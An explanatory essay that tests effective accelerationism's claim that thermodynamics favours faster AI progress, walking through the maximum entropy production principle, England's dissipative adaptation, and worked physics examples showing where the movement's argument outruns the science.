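# The maximum entropy production principle in effective accelerationism's case for faster AI

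## What effective accelerationism takes from thermodynamics

Effective accelerationism (e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack") is a movement that wants technology, and AI above all, to advance faster. A pseudonymous user called Beff Jezos introduced it on Twitter in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, and two months later he and another pseudonymous user, bayeslord, published its principles. In December 2023, Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google before leaving to found Extropic, which designs AI chips. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement whose followers try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them fear that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. E/acc's supporters think this fear is overblown. They oppose most regulation of AI and expect competition between companies to keep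 it useful and safe.

Verdon traces the basis of effective accelerationism to thermodynamics, the physics of heat and work. He holds that its laws favour matter that captures more energy and turns it into more entropy, and that life, markets and AI are all matter of this kind. He also gives arguments for fast technological progress that need no physics, such as that past progress made people richer and healthier.

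### Entropy, free energy and the second law

Thermodynamics began with the study of steam engines. In the 1820s, the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out that no engine can turn all the heat of its fuel into motion. The German physicist Rudolf Clausius later took up Carnot's book and in 1865 coined the word "entropy" for the share of energy that nobody can use (Quanta Magazine, 2024). Physicists now define entropy as a measure of how many microscopic arrangements are consistent with a system's observed properties. The molecules of a gas can be arranged in far more ways when the gas is spread through a room than when it is squeezed into a corner, so the spread-out gas has higher entropy. The second law of thermodynamics is that the total entropy of an isolated system does not decrease.

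A small calculation makes this concrete. Take two large blocks of metal, one at 400 kelvin (127 °C) and one at 300 kelvin (27 °C), and let 1,000 joules of heat pass from the hot block to the cold one. A body that gives up heat loses entropy equal to the heat divided by its temperature, and a body that takes in heat gains entropy by the same rule:

- the hot block loses 1,000 / 400 = 2.50 joules per kelvin
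- the cold block gains 1,000 / 300 = 3.33 joules per kelvin
- the total rises by about 0.83 joules per kelvin

If the heat flowed the other way, the total would fall by 0.83 joules per kelvin, which the second law rules out. The law therefore determines the direction of the flow but not its rate. If a thick copper bar joined the blocks, the 1,000 joules might cross in a second; with foam packed between them, the crossing might take a day. Both flows obey the second law and create 0.83 joules per kelvin of entropy, but the rate of entropy production is 0.83 watts per kelvin with the copper and about 0.00001 with the foam. Clausius wrote that the entropy of the universe "tends to a maximum", without specifying how fast.

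The same blocks illustrate free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work. A perfect engine running between 400 and 300 kelvin could turn a quarter of the heat, 250 joules, into work such as lifting a weight. If the heat leaks across instead, those 250 joules of work are lost. Physicists call this loss dissipation, and it equals the colder temperature times the entropy created (300 × 0.83 = 250). Capturing free energy is therefore different from dissipating it. The perfect engine captures all 250 joules and creates no entropy until someone uses the work. In practice, people and animals do use it, and nearly all of it ends up as heat, so those who use a lot of energy also produce a lot of entropy.

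Left alone, the blocks would reach the same temperature and nothing more would happen. Living things avoid this because they are driven systems, which an outside source of work keeps out of equilibrium. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains the difference with a dish of bacteria in a warm water bath. The bath trades heat with the dish and can only bring it towards equilibrium. A drive supplies energy that can do mechanical or chemical work, as sunlight does for the surface of the Earth. A driven system may settle into a steady state, in which its large-scale properties stay constant while energy flows through it, as a candle flame keeps its shape. It can also keep its own entropy low if its surroundings gain at least as much entropy as it sheds. The essay points out that the universe as a whole is not a driven system, since nothing exists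 outside it to drive it.

### The argument of the *Notes*

Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out their case in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of points published on 10 July 2022 that they describe as "quickly put together". They begin with the origin of life, which they attribute to dissipative adaptation. The American physicist Jeremy England proposed that, through this process, matter driven by an external energy source can come to favour arrangements whose formation absorbed and dissipated much work. In their paraphrase, matter rearranges itself to extract energy from its surroundings, and the energy helps it survive and copy itself.

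The rest of their argument depends on their second point, the claim that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has adapted to capture more free energy and convert it to more entropy. They derive this from the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem". No single theorem has that name, which mixes together the Crooks relation, the Jarzynski equality and the older fluctuation–dissipation theorem. England builds on the Crooks relation, an exact formula that links the odds of a process and of its reverse to the entropy the process produces. The link is indeed exponential. For the two blocks of metal, heat flowing from hot to cold is more likely than the same heat flowing back by a factor of *e* raised to the power of about 6 × 10²². But the Crooks relation compares a process only with its own reversal. Ranking different futures requires further steps, and England's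 formula includes them only with extra terms that the founders leave out.

The list then extends the principle to life, intelligence and society. On this account, living things replicate because more consumers of free energy convert it faster, which is "more optimal, thermodynamically speaking", and evolution is a special case of the same principle. Intelligence is the principle at work on a shorter timescale, because it lets an organism spot patterns that help it get resources. Consciousness appears when intelligence passes some threshold of scale. Many conscious agents together form "meta-organisms", such as companies and states, which compete for resources under capitalism and together make up a larger organism, civilisation. Capitalism is itself a form of intelligence, because it keeps moving resources to the organisations that use them well.

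*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* cites no physics for these later steps. The founders credit the idea of capitalism as intelligence to Nick Land, the British philosopher behind an earlier accelerationism, and they appeal to a theorem of population genetics for the value of competition. England's mathematics covers matter that exchanges heat with a bath while a drive does work on it, and a stock market is very different from such a system. The founders present their extension of the physics as a deduction, though it may be fruitful as an analogy.

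Jezos and bayeslord also change what free energy is converted to as their list goes on. At the start, matter captures free energy and converts it to entropy, but by the time they reach civilisation, the product is "utility". A forest fire produces a lot of entropy without producing anything useful. The founders never explain why a physical bias towards entropy, if there is one, should also be a bias towards things that people find useful.

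Jezos and bayeslord say effective accelerationism aims to follow the "will of the universe", by which they mean leaning into the thermodynamic bias towards larger and smarter civilisations. They want people to accelerate this process, not only acknowledge it. For a new technology, they recommend letting the free market discover its uses, because they think heavy regulation suppresses the variety a system needs to adapt. They also profess no particular loyalty to biology. Most free energy lies beyond the Earth, they reason, and intelligence will have to move to non-biological hardware to reach it. They tell people alarmed by AI that higher forms of intelligence are better at finding resources and that nature will statistically favour those forms.

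### Verdon's interviews and the maximum entropy production principle

The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* contains a blunter version, from December 2023, shortly after Forbes had named him. Verdon told Fridman that life is a sort of fire that seeks out free energy and tries to grow, and that configurations of matter that are better at acquiring free energy and dissipating heat are "exponentially more likely". Fridman asked why pockets of complexity should arise in a universe that is running down. Verdon answered that people are far more efficient at producing heat than a rock of similar mass. He added that the universe "wants to produce more entropy" and is "more optimal at producing entropy" with life in it, because life finds free energy and burns it.

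The comparison with the rock correctly shows that living bodies produce entropy quickly. A resting adult gives off roughly 100 watts of heat, which at room temperature comes to about 0.3 watts per kelvin of entropy production, while a rock at the same temperature as its surroundings produces practically none. But Verdon needs the further claim that matter came to life *because* living bodies produce entropy quickly, which the comparison does not establish.

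The maximum entropy production (MEP) principle is a similar conjecture in physics. It holds that a system out of equilibrium settles into the state, or takes the path, that produces entropy fastest within its constraints. It is most closely associated with Hans Ziegler, Garth Paltridge and Roderick Dewar. The founders mention none of these scientists in the *Notes*, and Verdon mentioned neither them nor the principle when he explained the physics to Fridman. The physicist he named was England, whose theory he said he supports. He did not invoke the principle in his latest long interview either. It would therefore be inaccurate to write that e/acc cites the MEP principle. Its founders cite dissipative adaptation, but their explanation of why it matters sounds much more like maximum entropy production. A defence of e/acc could draw on either idea, and the two need separate tests.

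The second law of thermodynamics does not optimise anything, and it does not favour fast entropy production over slow. Slow heat flow through foam and fast heat flow through copper both satisfy it, as do a dead planet and a living one. Some of the movement's writing suggests otherwise. Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, quotes an e/acc manifesto that claims a basis in the second law and calls the universe "an optimization process creating life". To get a preference for the faster route, one has to add a further principle and defend it.

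The movement's style also makes its thermodynamic claims harder to interpret. The Beff Jezos account once posted, "We're building the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us", a line quoted in the introduction to *Guillaume Verdon*, an interview in Reason magazine. Verdon told Fridman that such talk is playful and that followers enjoy leaving outsiders unsure whether they are serious. The meaning of "entropy" also changes. He told Fridman that e/acc is "pushing for entropy, novelty, disruption", where it means something like variety. In a 2024 remark that organism.earth's *Guillaume Verdon* reproduces, he praised AI for helping people to minimise their "path entropy", meaning their uncertainty about the future. Neither of these is measured in joules per kelvin, as thermodynamic entropy is, so a theorem about heat does not automatically apply to them.

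### Persistence and the Kardashev scale

Verdon's newest formulation, which centres on persistence, comes from Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an interview with the physicist Steve Hsu. It was recorded at Manifest, a forecasting festival in Berkeley, California, which ran on 12–14 June 2026 according to the organisers' announcement, *Come to Manifest 2026! (June 12-14)* (2026). Verdon argued that systems that last are those that accumulate free energy, and that they have to become smarter to keep doing so in a complicated world. He still tied progress to a "generalized second law of thermodynamics" and called progress inevitable.

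This physical claim is more cautious than the one he made to Fridman, because it does not assume that the universe tends toward faster entropy production. It is close to a truism for living things, which die without a supply of free energy, but it does not hold for matter in general. A granite boulder captures almost no free energy and can outlast every organism around it. The claim also does not imply that the organism that captures the most energy lasts the longest.

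The moral claim, however, has grown. Verdon now describes e/acc as a framework for working out what is good from physics, and offers it as a rival to the view that pleasure is good and suffering bad. He considers pleasure and pain only noisy signals of whether an organism will survive, so he would measure survival directly and maximise the "coherence time of civilization". He cited the British neuroscientist Karl Friston in support and said that papers with members of Friston's school were on the way. Friston's "free energy", unlike the thermodynamic quantity, is a statistical measure of how badly an organism's model predicts what the organism senses, and in his theory organisms keep it low. Verdon told Manifold that keeping surprise low goes together with capturing more thermodynamic free energy, but that connection needs a separate argument.

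Verdon measures progress by the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use. A Type I civilisation uses as much power as the sunlight that reaches the Earth, Type II the whole output of the Sun, and Type III that of a galaxy. Humanity would have to use several thousand times more power than it does now to reach Type I. Verdon advises young people to find the work that moves civilisation furthest up this scale. But later in the same recording, answering a question from Hsu's collaborator Lei Huang, he said that the ultimate good is a civilisation's total intelligence, which is its wattage multiplied by its intelligence per watt. He takes pride in chips meant to deliver 10,000 times more intelligence per watt. Such a chip would produce one ten-thousandth as much entropy for the same amount of thinking. Somebody who valued entropy production for itself would have no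 reason to want that, so by 2026 entropy seems to be a by-product of what Verdon is after.

How does any of this become a policy on AI? Verdon gave Fridman the connecting claim when he described e/acc's core thesis: thermodynamic adaptation produced humanity, and "that process is good and we should keep it going". He trusts markets to do the steering. Companies should be liable for what their AI systems do, he said, customers will avoid unreliable products, and competition will therefore select for safe AI better than "heavy-handed regulations" would. The founders have not set the argument out formally. In numbered form it runs:

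1. Driven matter tends towards arrangements that capture and dissipate more energy.
2. Life, intelligence, markets and AI are instances of this tendency.
3. So thermodynamics favours futures that contain more of them.
4. This process is good, and people should help it along.

Therefore people should accelerate AI and leave it largely to markets.

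## The maximum entropy production principle and its tests

The founders' first premise is that driven matter tends to dissipate more. The second law cannot support this premise, but the MEP principle could if it were true and general enough. However, several different claims are called the MEP principle, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

All of them use the language of forces and flows. A temperature difference is a force, and the heat that runs down it is a flow. A voltage is a force, and the electric current is a flow. Entropy production is a product of the two: a current I across a voltage V at temperature T produces entropy at the rate IV/T. The main versions are:

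- Hans Ziegler, a Swiss engineer, held that for given forces, the flows at each point of a material are the ones that produce entropy fastest.
- Garth Paltridge, an Australian climate scientist, suggested in 1975 that the climate settles into the steady state with the highest entropy production.
- Roderick Dewar, then at the French agricultural research institute INRA, tried in 2003 to derive the principle from the statistics of microscopic paths.
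- Rod Swenson proposed in 1989 that a system takes, at every moment, whichever available path uses up the driving force fastest.

### Ziegler's maximum and Prigogine's minimum

Ziegler's version is the least controversial. It takes as known how entropy production depends on the flows, and is used to find which flows a given set of forces will cause. For a single current in a wire, the answer is Ohm's law, which looks almost like a tautology. The rule has more content when two flows affect each other, as heat and electricity do in a thermocouple. It then requires the temperature difference to affect the electric current exactly as strongly, in matching units, as the voltage affects the heat flow. Polettini (2013), in *Fact-Checking Ziegler's Maximum Entropy Production Principle beyond the Linear Regime*, proves that any departure from this symmetry would lower entropy production at the same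 forces. His proof covers the linear regime, close to equilibrium, where doubling a force doubles its flow. The principle is sound there, but it only relates coefficients and doesn't imply that matter will organise itself.

The Belgian chemist Ilya Prigogine proved a theorem that sounds like the opposite, that in the same regime the steady state is the one with the *least* entropy production. Take two 1-ohm resistors in series across 10 volts, and suppose the junction between them starts at 2 volts. Then 8 amperes flow in through the first resistor and only 2 flow out through the second, and together they give off 64 + 4 = 68 watts of heat. Charge builds up at the junction and raises its voltage until the two currents are equal, at 5 volts. The resistors then give off 25 + 25 = 50 watts, the lowest total possible.

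Polettini explains that the two results do not conflict because they vary different things. Ziegler's principle compares possible laws relating flows to forces. Prigogine's theorem takes those laws as given and compares states of the system, so it accounts for the steady state and Ziegler's principle does not. At least near equilibrium, Prigogine's theorem contradicts the expectation that a system dissipates more as it settles down.

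### Paltridge's climate

A planet modelled as two boxes illustrates Paltridge's version. The warm box absorbs 100 watts per square metre more sunlight than the cold one. Each box radiates heat to space at the rate a + bT, where T is its temperature, a is a constant and b is 2 watts per square metre per kelvin. Winds and ocean currents carry a heat flow F from the warm box to the cold one. In a steady state, each box loses as much heat as it gains. Subtracting the cold box's heat balance from the warm box's gives a temperature gap of (100 − 2F)/b, or 50 − F kelvin.

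The flow produces entropy at the rate F(1/T_cold − 1/T_warm), which is roughly F(100 − 2F)/(bT²). With an average temperature of 280 kelvin:

| Heat flow F (W/m²) | Temperature gap (K) | Entropy production (mW/m² per K) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 10 | 40 | 5.1 |
| 25 | 25 | 8.0 |
| 40 | 10 | 5.1 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 |

Entropy production is zero when no heat flows. It is also zero at a flow of 50, because the boxes then have the same temperature and heat moving between equal temperatures creates no entropy. Production peaks at F = 25, where the temperature gap has halved from 50 to 25 kelvin.

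Energy balance allows every row of this table, so something else must determine the heat flow. If a solid slab joined the boxes, its conductivity would determine it. A slab that passed 0.1 watts per square metre for each kelvin of temperature difference would carry about 4.5 watts per square metre, far from the value at the peak. Paltridge proposed that air and water have so many ways of moving heat that they are free to reach the maximum.

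Paltridge's results were better than one might expect from so little physics. Singh and O'Neill (2022) report in *The climate system and the second law of thermodynamics* that his first model, which divided the Earth into ten boxes from pole to pole, produced realistic heat flows towards the poles. A two-dimensional version in 1978 matched the global pattern of temperature and cloud surprisingly well. But S. D. Mobbs noted in 1982 that much of the match probably came from the model's albedo, the share of sunlight that each region reflects, which Paltridge had taken from observations. Even with the observed albedo, the model's ocean heat transport was quite wrong in some regions.

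Vertical transport is a bigger problem. Paltridge's models maximised only the entropy production from moving heat horizontally, but most of the Earth's entropy production comes from vertical flows. Singh and O'Neill report that attempts to apply the principle to vertical flows often gave impossible answers. Some solutions put dense air on top of light air, which would overturn at once, and others had layers of atmosphere that destroy entropy, in breach of the second law. Because the principle works for the smaller part of the entropy production and fails for the larger part, its success looks more like a lucky fit than evidence of a law.

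The principle has also done poorly at predicting changes in climate. One application predicted almost no warming at the poles after a doubling of carbon dioxide, because it left out the melting of reflective ice. Another implied a steady global temperature through deep time, which is hard to reconcile with the ice ages. The principle also ignores relevant physics. In the two-box model, the best flow is 25 whatever the value of b, and the calculation includes neither the planet's rotation nor the thickness of its air, though both affect how winds carry heat. A modeller can add such facts as constraints, but enough constraints determine the answer without the principle. Singh and O'Neill conclude that the principle's validity and usefulness "remain aspirational".

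### Dewar's derivation

A proof could still rescue a principle with mixed evidence. Dewar (2003), in *Information theory explanation of the fluctuation theorem, maximum entropy production*, offered one, using a method of the American physicist Edwin Jaynes. Jaynes recommended spreading probabilities as widely as the known facts about a system allow, so as to assume nothing else. Dewar applied this to paths, meaning complete microscopic histories of a system:

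1. He fixes the average starting state and the average flows across the boundary, and spreads the probability over all paths as widely as these allow. Leaving aside terms for the endpoints, a path's probability is then proportional to exp(τσ/2k), where τ is its duration, σ its rate of entropy production and k Boltzmann's constant.
2. He shows that the width of this spread is roughly the logarithm of W, the number of paths that produce entropy at the average rate.
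3. He assumes that W increases with entropy production. Making the spread as wide as possible then means making entropy production as high as possible.

The formula in step 1 gives the odds of a path relative to its reversal, much as the Crooks relation does. Only step 3 introduces the maximum. *A discussion on maximum entropy production and information theory* (Bruers, 2007) describes a solvable model in which that step's assumption is false. In a simple version, a parcel of heat moves left or right at each of ten moments. Of the 1,024 sequences, 252 have no net flow, 120 have a net flow of four to the right, and one has all ten parcels moving right. If a force pushes to the right, a larger net flow in that direction produces more entropy, but fewer paths achieve it. W therefore falls as entropy production rises, and Dewar's reasoning selects the minimum.

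Dewar gave a second derivation of the principle in 2005. *Comments on a derivation and application of the “maximum entropy production” principle* (Grinstein and Linsker, 2007) identifies its faulty step. Dewar approximates the distribution of possible flows by a bell curve centred on the average flow F, which is accurate only for flows close to F. He then uses this curve in a theorem that compares each flow f with its opposite, −f. Both can be close to F only if F is close to zero, so the step is valid only near equilibrium.

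The same model of left and right moves shows how large the error is. If F is the average flow as a fraction of its maximum, the force per step needed to sustain it is exactly arctanh F, while Dewar's approximation gives F/(1 − F²). At F = 0.1 the two agree to within 1%. At F = 0.9 the true force is 1.47 and the approximation gives 4.74, more than three times the true value. Dewar conceded the point in 2009, according to Singh and O'Neill.

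*Comment on an information theoretic approach to the study of non-equilibrium* (Paquette, 2010) disputes step 1. Dewar's formula gives equal probability to any two paths with the same starting state and the same average flows. For example, the momentum of a pollen grain jostled by water molecules might rise slightly and return to zero, or swing wildly and return to zero. Both paths start in the same state, and the grain gains no net energy in either, so Dewar's formula makes them equally likely. In the standard theory of such motion, the wild path is much less likely, with a penalty in the exponent that grows as the square of the swing. This objection is more basic than the others because everything in both of his papers depends on Dewar's formula.

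Dewar also suggested that his method might cover economies and biological populations, which is close to what e/acc's founders would need. He limited this to quantities that obey a local conservation law, as energy does. Even then, the maximised quantity would be a "generalised entropy production" defined by analogy, which need not involve heat.

### Restricting the principle, or reinterpreting it

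Ziegler's version can also fail away from equilibrium. Polettini's simplest example is two separate pipes, one with smooth flow, where the pressure loss is proportional to the flow, and one with turbulent flow, where it is proportional to the flow squared. Entropy production is force times flow, so the total has one term proportional to the square of the first flow and another proportional to the cube of the second. Ziegler's rule makes each force proportional to the derivative of entropy production with respect to its flow, with the same factor for every force. Differentiating multiplies the squared term by 2 and the cubed term by 3, so the smooth pipe needs a factor of 1/2 and the turbulent pipe a factor of 1/3, and no common factor gives the right pressure loss in both.

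Di Vita (2014), in *On a necessary criterion for stability of steady solutions*, argues against the version of the principle used to select steady states. He considers the complex Ginzburg–Landau equation, which describes how weak oscillations grow and spread in many media. He rescales the equation so that its steady states become those of an electrically conducting fluid, with internal entropy production unchanged. In the fluid, a steady state can be stable only if it gives off the least heat, so the same must hold for the oscillations. A medium may be at rest or oscillate steadily, and each of these stable states is at a local minimum of entropy production, while the maxima are unstable. Di Vita's mapping relies on several approximations, so his argument is weaker than a direct proof, but he also cites simulations in which entropy production peaks near the transition between two such states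 and falls on either side.

The best-known defenders of the principle, Leonid Martyushev and Vladimir Seleznev, think its critics have tested it outside its range. *The restrictions of the Maximum Entropy Production Principle* (Martyushev and Seleznev, 2013) lists five restrictions. One of the two that matter most here is that Ziegler's principle yields only the local relation between forces and flows. It does not predict how the entropy production of a whole system will develop, which on their account "can demonstrate here any behavior". Di Vita's example therefore doesn't count against Ziegler's principle, but the principle also cannot be used to predict that civilisations will dissipate more.

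The other is that the principle applies to "complex" processes, whose parts influence each other, and not to "compound" ones, whose parts produce entropy independently. Martyushev and Seleznev use this distinction against the American chemist John Ross and his colleagues, who had offered sets of chemical reactions as counterexamples. It would also rule out Polettini's two pipes. It does not obviously rule out his second example, a system that hops between three states, because its two currents affect each other and Ziegler's rule still fails. Martyushev and Seleznev call the principle a working hypothesis outside the linear regime. They also accept that an engineer who joins components with known, unchanging properties can make a compound system's entropy production behave in any way. A computer chip seems to be such a system.

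They nevertheless favour a broader principle for evolving systems, which they expect to extend to biology, economics and society. They propose testing it by measuring entropy production when a complex system switches from one form to another. If the most probable form were the one with the least entropy production, the broader principle would be false. This is a fair test, though Martyushev (2007) had been less open to refutation, writing in *Do nonequilibrium processes have features in common?* that contrary experiments would merely mark out where the principle applies.

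Dewar (2009), in *Maximum Entropy Production as an Inference Algorithm*, instead presents the principle as a method for drawing predictions from physical assumptions, with no physical content of its own. If a prediction fails, the scientist has left a constraint out of the assumptions and should look for it. This is a reasonable view of a statistical method, and a failure can be informative, but it means that no observation could refute the principle. It also makes the principle useless to e/acc, because a method for drawing predictions does not push matter towards anything.

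### Silver chains and the Kardashev scale

Good laboratory tests are rare, partly because the maximum is usually hard to calculate. Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin (2026), in *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production*, avoided this problem by using a simple circuit whose maximum they knew in advance. They suspended silver particles in alcohol between two steel needles 6 millimetres apart, and connected the needles to a voltage source through a resistor. At first the liquid hardly conducts. Then the electric field polarises the particles, they link up into a chain, and the resistance between the needles falls sharply. Since the source voltage is fixed, the circuit's total dissipation is proportional to the current. The current can't exceed the source voltage divided by the resistor's resistance, which it would reach if the chain had no resistance.

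In 21 tabulated runs with a single sample of silver flakes, the final current averaged 0.966 of this maximum. The table lists only samples that formed a chain, so the average describes what happens once a chain exists. Flakes formed none at low voltages, and some nanowire samples formed none under the same conditions in which others did. An average of 0.966 means that the chain's resistance was about 3.5% of the resistor's. A copper wire between the needles would have brought the current closer to the maximum, so the interesting result is that the particles assembled a conductor by themselves.

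The team then connected two samples in parallel. In 14 of 15 runs only one formed a chain, and the exception was at 300 volts, the highest voltage they tried. Ordinary circuit theory explains this. Parallel samples share a voltage, so the first chain to form lowers the voltage on both, leaving too little for a second chain. Han and colleagues see this as support for Swenson's law, because the faster path prevents the other from forming. They add that the steady-state version seems to predict two chains, which together should conduct better than one. If so, the experiment counts against the version of the principle closest to Paltridge's.

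It also matters whose entropy production one measures. The heat given off inside the chain peaks when its resistance equals the resistor's, and then falls as the chain improves. The circuit's total keeps rising because the heat moves into the resistor. And even the total rises only because the source holds the voltage fixed. If it held the current I fixed instead, the total would be I² times the combined resistance, which a better chain lowers. For a resistor of 500 kilohms, the figures in milliwatts are:

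| Resistance between the needles (kilohms) | Heat between the needles, 100 V source | Total heat, 100 V source | Total heat, 0.1 mA source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 55 |
| 500 | 5.0 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 19.2 | 5.2 |

The chain raises total dissipation about tenfold when the voltage is fixed, but cuts it about tenfold when the current is fixed. The particles would probably still link up at fixed current, since the voltage across the liquid would start at 500 volts, more than enough to assemble a chain in the actual experiment. So self-organisation can raise or lower dissipation depending on the power supply, and Martyushev and Seleznev regard it as an open question whether the principle applies in the same way to fixed forces and fixed flows.

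Han and colleagues nonetheless extend their result to civilisation. They describe the climb up the Kardashev scale, Verdon's measure of progress, as "not optional or cultural" but the thermodynamic course of any long-lived technological biosphere. Their evidence is a curve fitted to about two centuries of human energy use, which grew by roughly 1.5% a year. Extended forward, the curve reaches Type I around the year 2600, Type II around 4100 and Type III around 5600. This calculation uses nothing from the silver experiment, and the curve would look the same if energy use had grown for purely economic reasons. The forecasts are also inconsistent, since elsewhere in the paper they give 200–500 years for Type I and a further 3,000–10,000 for Type II, whereas the curve puts Type II about 1,500 years after Type I.

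The extrapolation to civilisations also lacks the advance calculation that made the experiment worth doing. Han and colleagues warn that any rate a system reaches can be called the maximum under its constraints, and that only a maximum calculated beforehand avoids this circularity. They have no such figure for a civilisation, since they expect it to keep escaping its constraints by spreading to new sources of energy. They also speculate that civilisations beyond Type II would run computers so efficient that they give off hardly any detectable waste heat, while still producing entropy as fast as possible. It is hard to see what astronomical observation could count against this.

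## Dissipative adaptation and how far it extends

Jezos and bayeslord actually cite dissipative adaptation, which has a better foundation than the MEP principle because England derived it from the exact Crooks relation. But the formula he and his colleagues derived has four terms, and the founders kept only one.

### From the Crooks relation to the cost of copying

If a film of a few molecules moving about in water were played backwards, the motion would still obey Newton's laws, but the two versions are not equally likely. Gavin Crooks showed in 1999 that the forward version is more likely by a factor of e^(Q/kT), where Q is the heat released into the water in the forward version, T is the water's temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, kT is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, roughly the energy of a single molecular collision. A process that releases 2 kT of heat is therefore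 e², or about 7.4, times more likely than its reversal, and one that releases 20 kT is about 500 million times more likely. The relation still holds when an outside field pushes the molecules around, as long as the field also runs backwards in the reversed version.

Nobody can track every atom in a real system, so England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, extended the relation to states that an observer can recognise, such as "one bacterium in the dish" and "two bacteria in the dish". Each of these states covers a vast number of atomic arrangements, so he averaged over them. The result is a minimum amount of entropy that a change must produce, which is higher the less likely the change is to undo itself.

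England applied this to *E. coli*, which can divide in about 20 minutes. To undo a division, one cell would have to fall apart into the food it came from. He estimated the odds of this from the cell's 1.6 billion peptide bonds, the links that hold proteins together, each of which lasts about 600 years in water. From those odds, he calculated that a division must release at least roughly 75 kT of heat per bond. Real cells release 220 kT per bond, which England concluded was less than three times the minimum. His estimate seems to make the reversal too unlikely, because it divides each bond's chance of breaking by the total number of bonds. If the bonds break independently, the minimum is nearer 33 kT per bond, or 43 with his allowance for the order inside a cell. Real cells release five to seven times that much, which is still fairly close to the minimum for something as complicated as a bacterium.

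A replicator has to dissipate at least this minimum, so a high minimum can count against it. England considered an RNA molecule that copies itself once an hour. RNA lasts about four years before it breaks down, which puts the minimum at 7 kilocalories per mole, and the copying reaction releases about 10. DNA lasts some 30 million years, so copying it at the same speed would require at least 16. The reaction can't supply that much, so thermodynamics rules out DNA copying itself this fast.

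*Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015), a commentary on England's work, rederives his relation in a different way and describes it as resting on "serious physical ideas". It also notes that a replicator that dissipates more heat has the potential to grow faster. The replicator won't necessarily do so, since an organism can also waste heat.

### What makes one outcome likelier than another

The *Notes* draw on a later paper. Perunov, Marsland and England (2016), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, compare two possible outcomes of the same starting state. They apply the extended Crooks relation to each and divide one result by the other. They also assume that the drive looks the same forwards and backwards, and that it runs long enough for the system to lose its memory of the start. The logarithm of the odds then has four parts:

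- Closeness to equilibrium: an outcome gains if the matter in it is arranged much as it would be without the drive.
- Ease of reversal: an outcome gains if the system could easily get back from it to the start in the same time.
- Average dissipation: an outcome gains if the system dissipated more work, on average, on the way to it.
- Spread of dissipation: an outcome loses if that amount varies widely from one run to the next.

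Suppose that outcome A dissipates 2 kT more than outcome B and that they are otherwise equal. A is then e² ≈ 7.4 times more likely than B. If A's reverse path is also e⁵ ≈ 150 times less likely than B's, the exponents add up to 2 − 5 = −3, and A becomes about 20 times less likely than B. When Jezos and bayeslord write that the universe "exponentially favors" matter that dissipates more, they leave out the likelihood of the reverse path.

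Being easy to undo can make an outcome more likely, because barriers slow movement in both directions. A low mountain pass, for example, makes it easier to reach the next valley and also easier to come back.

For example, a microscopic bead in water might be balanced on a ridge between two valleys, one 10 kT deep and the other 12 kT deep. If the top of the ridge is symmetrical, the bead is equally likely to fall either way, although falling into the deeper valley releases 2 kT more heat. The formula gives the right answer because the bead is e² times less likely to climb back out of the deeper valley, which exactly cancels the e² factor from the extra heat. If the bead has time to hop back and forth many times, its chance of being at the top no longer depends on where it started. The reversal terms are then equal, and the bead is 7.4 times as likely to be in the deeper valley. Dissipation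 therefore predicts the outcome only in the second case, and one has to know the barriers to tell which case applies.

Perunov and colleagues give an example in which dissipation does predict the outcome. A particle sits in the middle of three wells while a drive moves the left well and the barrier in front of it up and down together. If the full swing is 10 kT, then at the most favourable moment of each cycle the particle is about 150 times more likely to jump left than right, and a leftward jump releases 5 kT of heat. But they set up the drive so that jumping back to the middle is equally hard from either outer well. They write that the general idea that probability flows towards more dissipation is "too simple to be true in general".

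The spread of dissipation can matter as much as the average. Suppose two outcomes each dissipate 5 kT on average, but one always dissipates exactly 5 kT and the other dissipates 0 or 10 kT with equal probability. The formula averages e^(−W/kT), where W is the dissipated work, so runs with little dissipation dominate the result. The variable outcome therefore counts as if it dissipated only 0.7 kT, and the constant one is about 74 times likelier if all else is equal.

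In a steady state, the spread term therefore cancels the average term completely, however much the system dissipates. Perunov and colleagues explain that the formula disregards energy dissipated in repeated cycles. It counts in an outcome's favour only the work that the system dissipated while reaching it, not what the system dissipates afterwards. The Kardashev scale measures a civilisation's continuing use of power, which the formula leaves out.

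The paper's other example is closer to biology. Two kinds of replicator, A and B, start with one individual each, and B copies itself twice as fast. By the time A has grown to about 22,000 on average, B has reached nearly 500 million. Among outcomes with the same total population, those with more B have produced more entropy and are more likely, as the theory predicts. But an outcome with a trillion B would have produced over a thousand times more entropy than the typical one, and its odds are about one in e²⁰⁰⁰, because B doesn't copy itself that fast. Entropy production predicts which outcome is more likely only when the outcomes are about equally hard to reverse. Perunov and colleagues admit that anyone could have predicted without thermodynamics that B would outnumber A.

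England's theory is therefore not a maximum principle like those in the previous section. In a draft of *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, Perunov, Marsland and England (2014) stated that maximising average dissipation alone does not pick out a likely outcome, because the spread in dissipation may be just as large. The founders' reading does have some basis in the published paper. In its popular summary, the three physicists wrote that the probability of reaching a state is "proportional to the thermodynamic flux" on the way there, without mentioning these conditions. A reader of the summary alone could easily come away with the e/acc version.

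### Broken glasses and tuned particles

Dissipative adaptation is a hypothesis about what the formula implies for large collections of particles. England (2015), in *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly*, describes the mechanism as a kind of ratchet. A system that absorbs energy from an external drive can cross a barrier too high for random thermal motion alone. If it then releases that energy as heat, it no longer has enough to cross back. The changes that last are therefore those that happen while the system is absorbing energy well, and over time the system's shape comes to reflect the drive.

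The argument requires an enormous variety of equally easy-to-reach arrangements, so that differences in dissipation can determine which one results. England calls this "a speculative hypothesis that must be tested empirically in particular systems". He also writes that "we cannot generally assume that dissipation rates must always increase over time". For example, a wine glass that resonates with a singer's note absorbs a lot of energy and may shatter. The shards are the product of a highly dissipative history, but they no longer resonate, so they dissipate less than the glass did. England adds that, near equilibrium, his mechanism is compatible with Prigogine's theorem of minimum entropy production.

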